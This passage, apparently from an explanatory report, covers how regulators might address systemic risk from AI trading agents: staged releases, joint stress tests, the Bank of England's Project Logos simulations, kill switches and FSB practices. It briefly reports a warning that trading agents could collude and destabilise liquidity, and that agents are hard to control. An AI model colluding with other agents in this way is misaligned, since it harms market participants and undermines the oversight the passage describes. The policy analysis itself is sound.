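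A staged release sends a change to a small group of users before everyone else. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million machines, although the company found the problem within 78 minutes. If it had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since promised to release such files in stages.

But waiting to install a security update is risky. Breeden warned that attackers can study a newly published repair to find the weakness it fixes, and then attack anyone who has not installed it. A staged release also reveals only faults that appear quickly, such as a crash that shows up in minutes. The racial gaps in the pymetrics recommendations would have needed much longer to become visible. And a bank may not be able to choose when it updates its software. The consortium noted that firms often get little notice of their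 suppliers' updates and have limited control over them.

Joint stress tests are designed to reveal harm that no firm could find alone. Suppose twenty funds each plan to raise £50 million in a crisis by selling the same bonds. Each plan may be reasonable, but together they require someone to buy £1 billion of bonds. From June 2023 to November 2024, the Bank of England ran such an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It asked them how they would respond to a severe shock, and then to one another's actions. Some funds were counting on loans that banks said they would probably refuse.

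The exercise found an inconsistency that testing each firm separately would have missed. But it took 17 months and relied on people's accounts of what they would do. A firm cannot reliably describe in advance how an AI agent will act, and may replace the agent's model before the test is over. To test agents, regulators would have to run the actual systems in a simulated market.

### From watching to testing

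The Bank of England's assessment of current AI use changed little between October 2025 and November 2026, but its officials became more concerned about what AI agents might do next. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall named herding as a possible risk, and said the Bank would usually raise any concerns with the firms first and then with regulators.

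Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed for AI. In April, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank was already examining possible economic scenarios and working with other countries on simulations of trading agents.

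The simulations became public in June as *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), a joint effort by the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They are building an artificial market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are LLM agents. They hope to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated by comparing the two groups under controlled conditions.

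Project Logos could help settle a disagreement between existing simulations. In Kohli's market, shared safety rules did more damage than shared opinions, but his agents followed formulas. The project will examine how LLM agents respond to constraints over time, so it may show whether they create similar selling rules for themselves. By early December 2026, the partners did not appear to have published any results.

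Breeden, who doubted that people could approve every action by an agent, raised market-wide stops at the end of June as a question for research, not as a planned rule. She also suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include public objectives, which might include not selling heavily into a falling market. But an agent's owner could lose money while others sold, and would then have reason to choose a different agent. Giving every agent the same public objective would also make them more alike, so if it were badly written, they could all make the same mistake.

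The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026). In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported. This warning was much broader than Hall's a year earlier, although it concerned possible rather than observed behaviour.

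The November *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in groups. Business Quarter adds that the Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The committee also warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, which could cause harm even if every agent did what its owner intended. In the Bank's October survey, 22% of the firms that answered in full had agents with "conditional autonomy", a level between acting within fixed limits and broad independence.

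International work has concentrated on how each firm manages its own systems. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators and is chaired by Bailey, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The FSB cannot make them binding, so national authorities would have to adopt them. Good testing at every firm would remove some shared errors, but a firm that tests its agent in isolation cannot find out what happens when hundreds of similar agents sell at once.

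| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| US market-wide halts and single-share price bands | In force |
| Ability of each algorithmic trading firm in the EU and UK to cancel all its orders at once | In force |
| UK rules for critical outside suppliers to finance | In force, but no supplier named by April 2026 |
| FSB's sound practices for AI | Consultation opened in June 2026, not binding |
| Market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models | Proposal |
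| Public objectives built into trading agents | Research idea |
| Project Logos | Research under way |

The UK rules for critical suppliers could cover AI companies, but only if the Treasury names them as critical. The parliamentary committee wanted it to name the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. EU supervisors acted sooner under a similar law, naming 19 technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

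These regimes mainly address suppliers whose service fails or is disrupted. They apply less easily to an AI model that keeps working but gives every bank the same wrong answer. Regulators could still use the information they collect about suppliers to find out which firms depend on the same model, and then test those firms' systems together.

Members of the Bank's consortium disagreed about whether AI needs such special treatment. Some questioned whether it creates market risks that older trading algorithms do not. Others pointed out that AI can respond differently to the same situation at different times, which makes a single test less informative. Repeating the test many times helps somewhat, and is much cheaper in a simulated market than in a real one.
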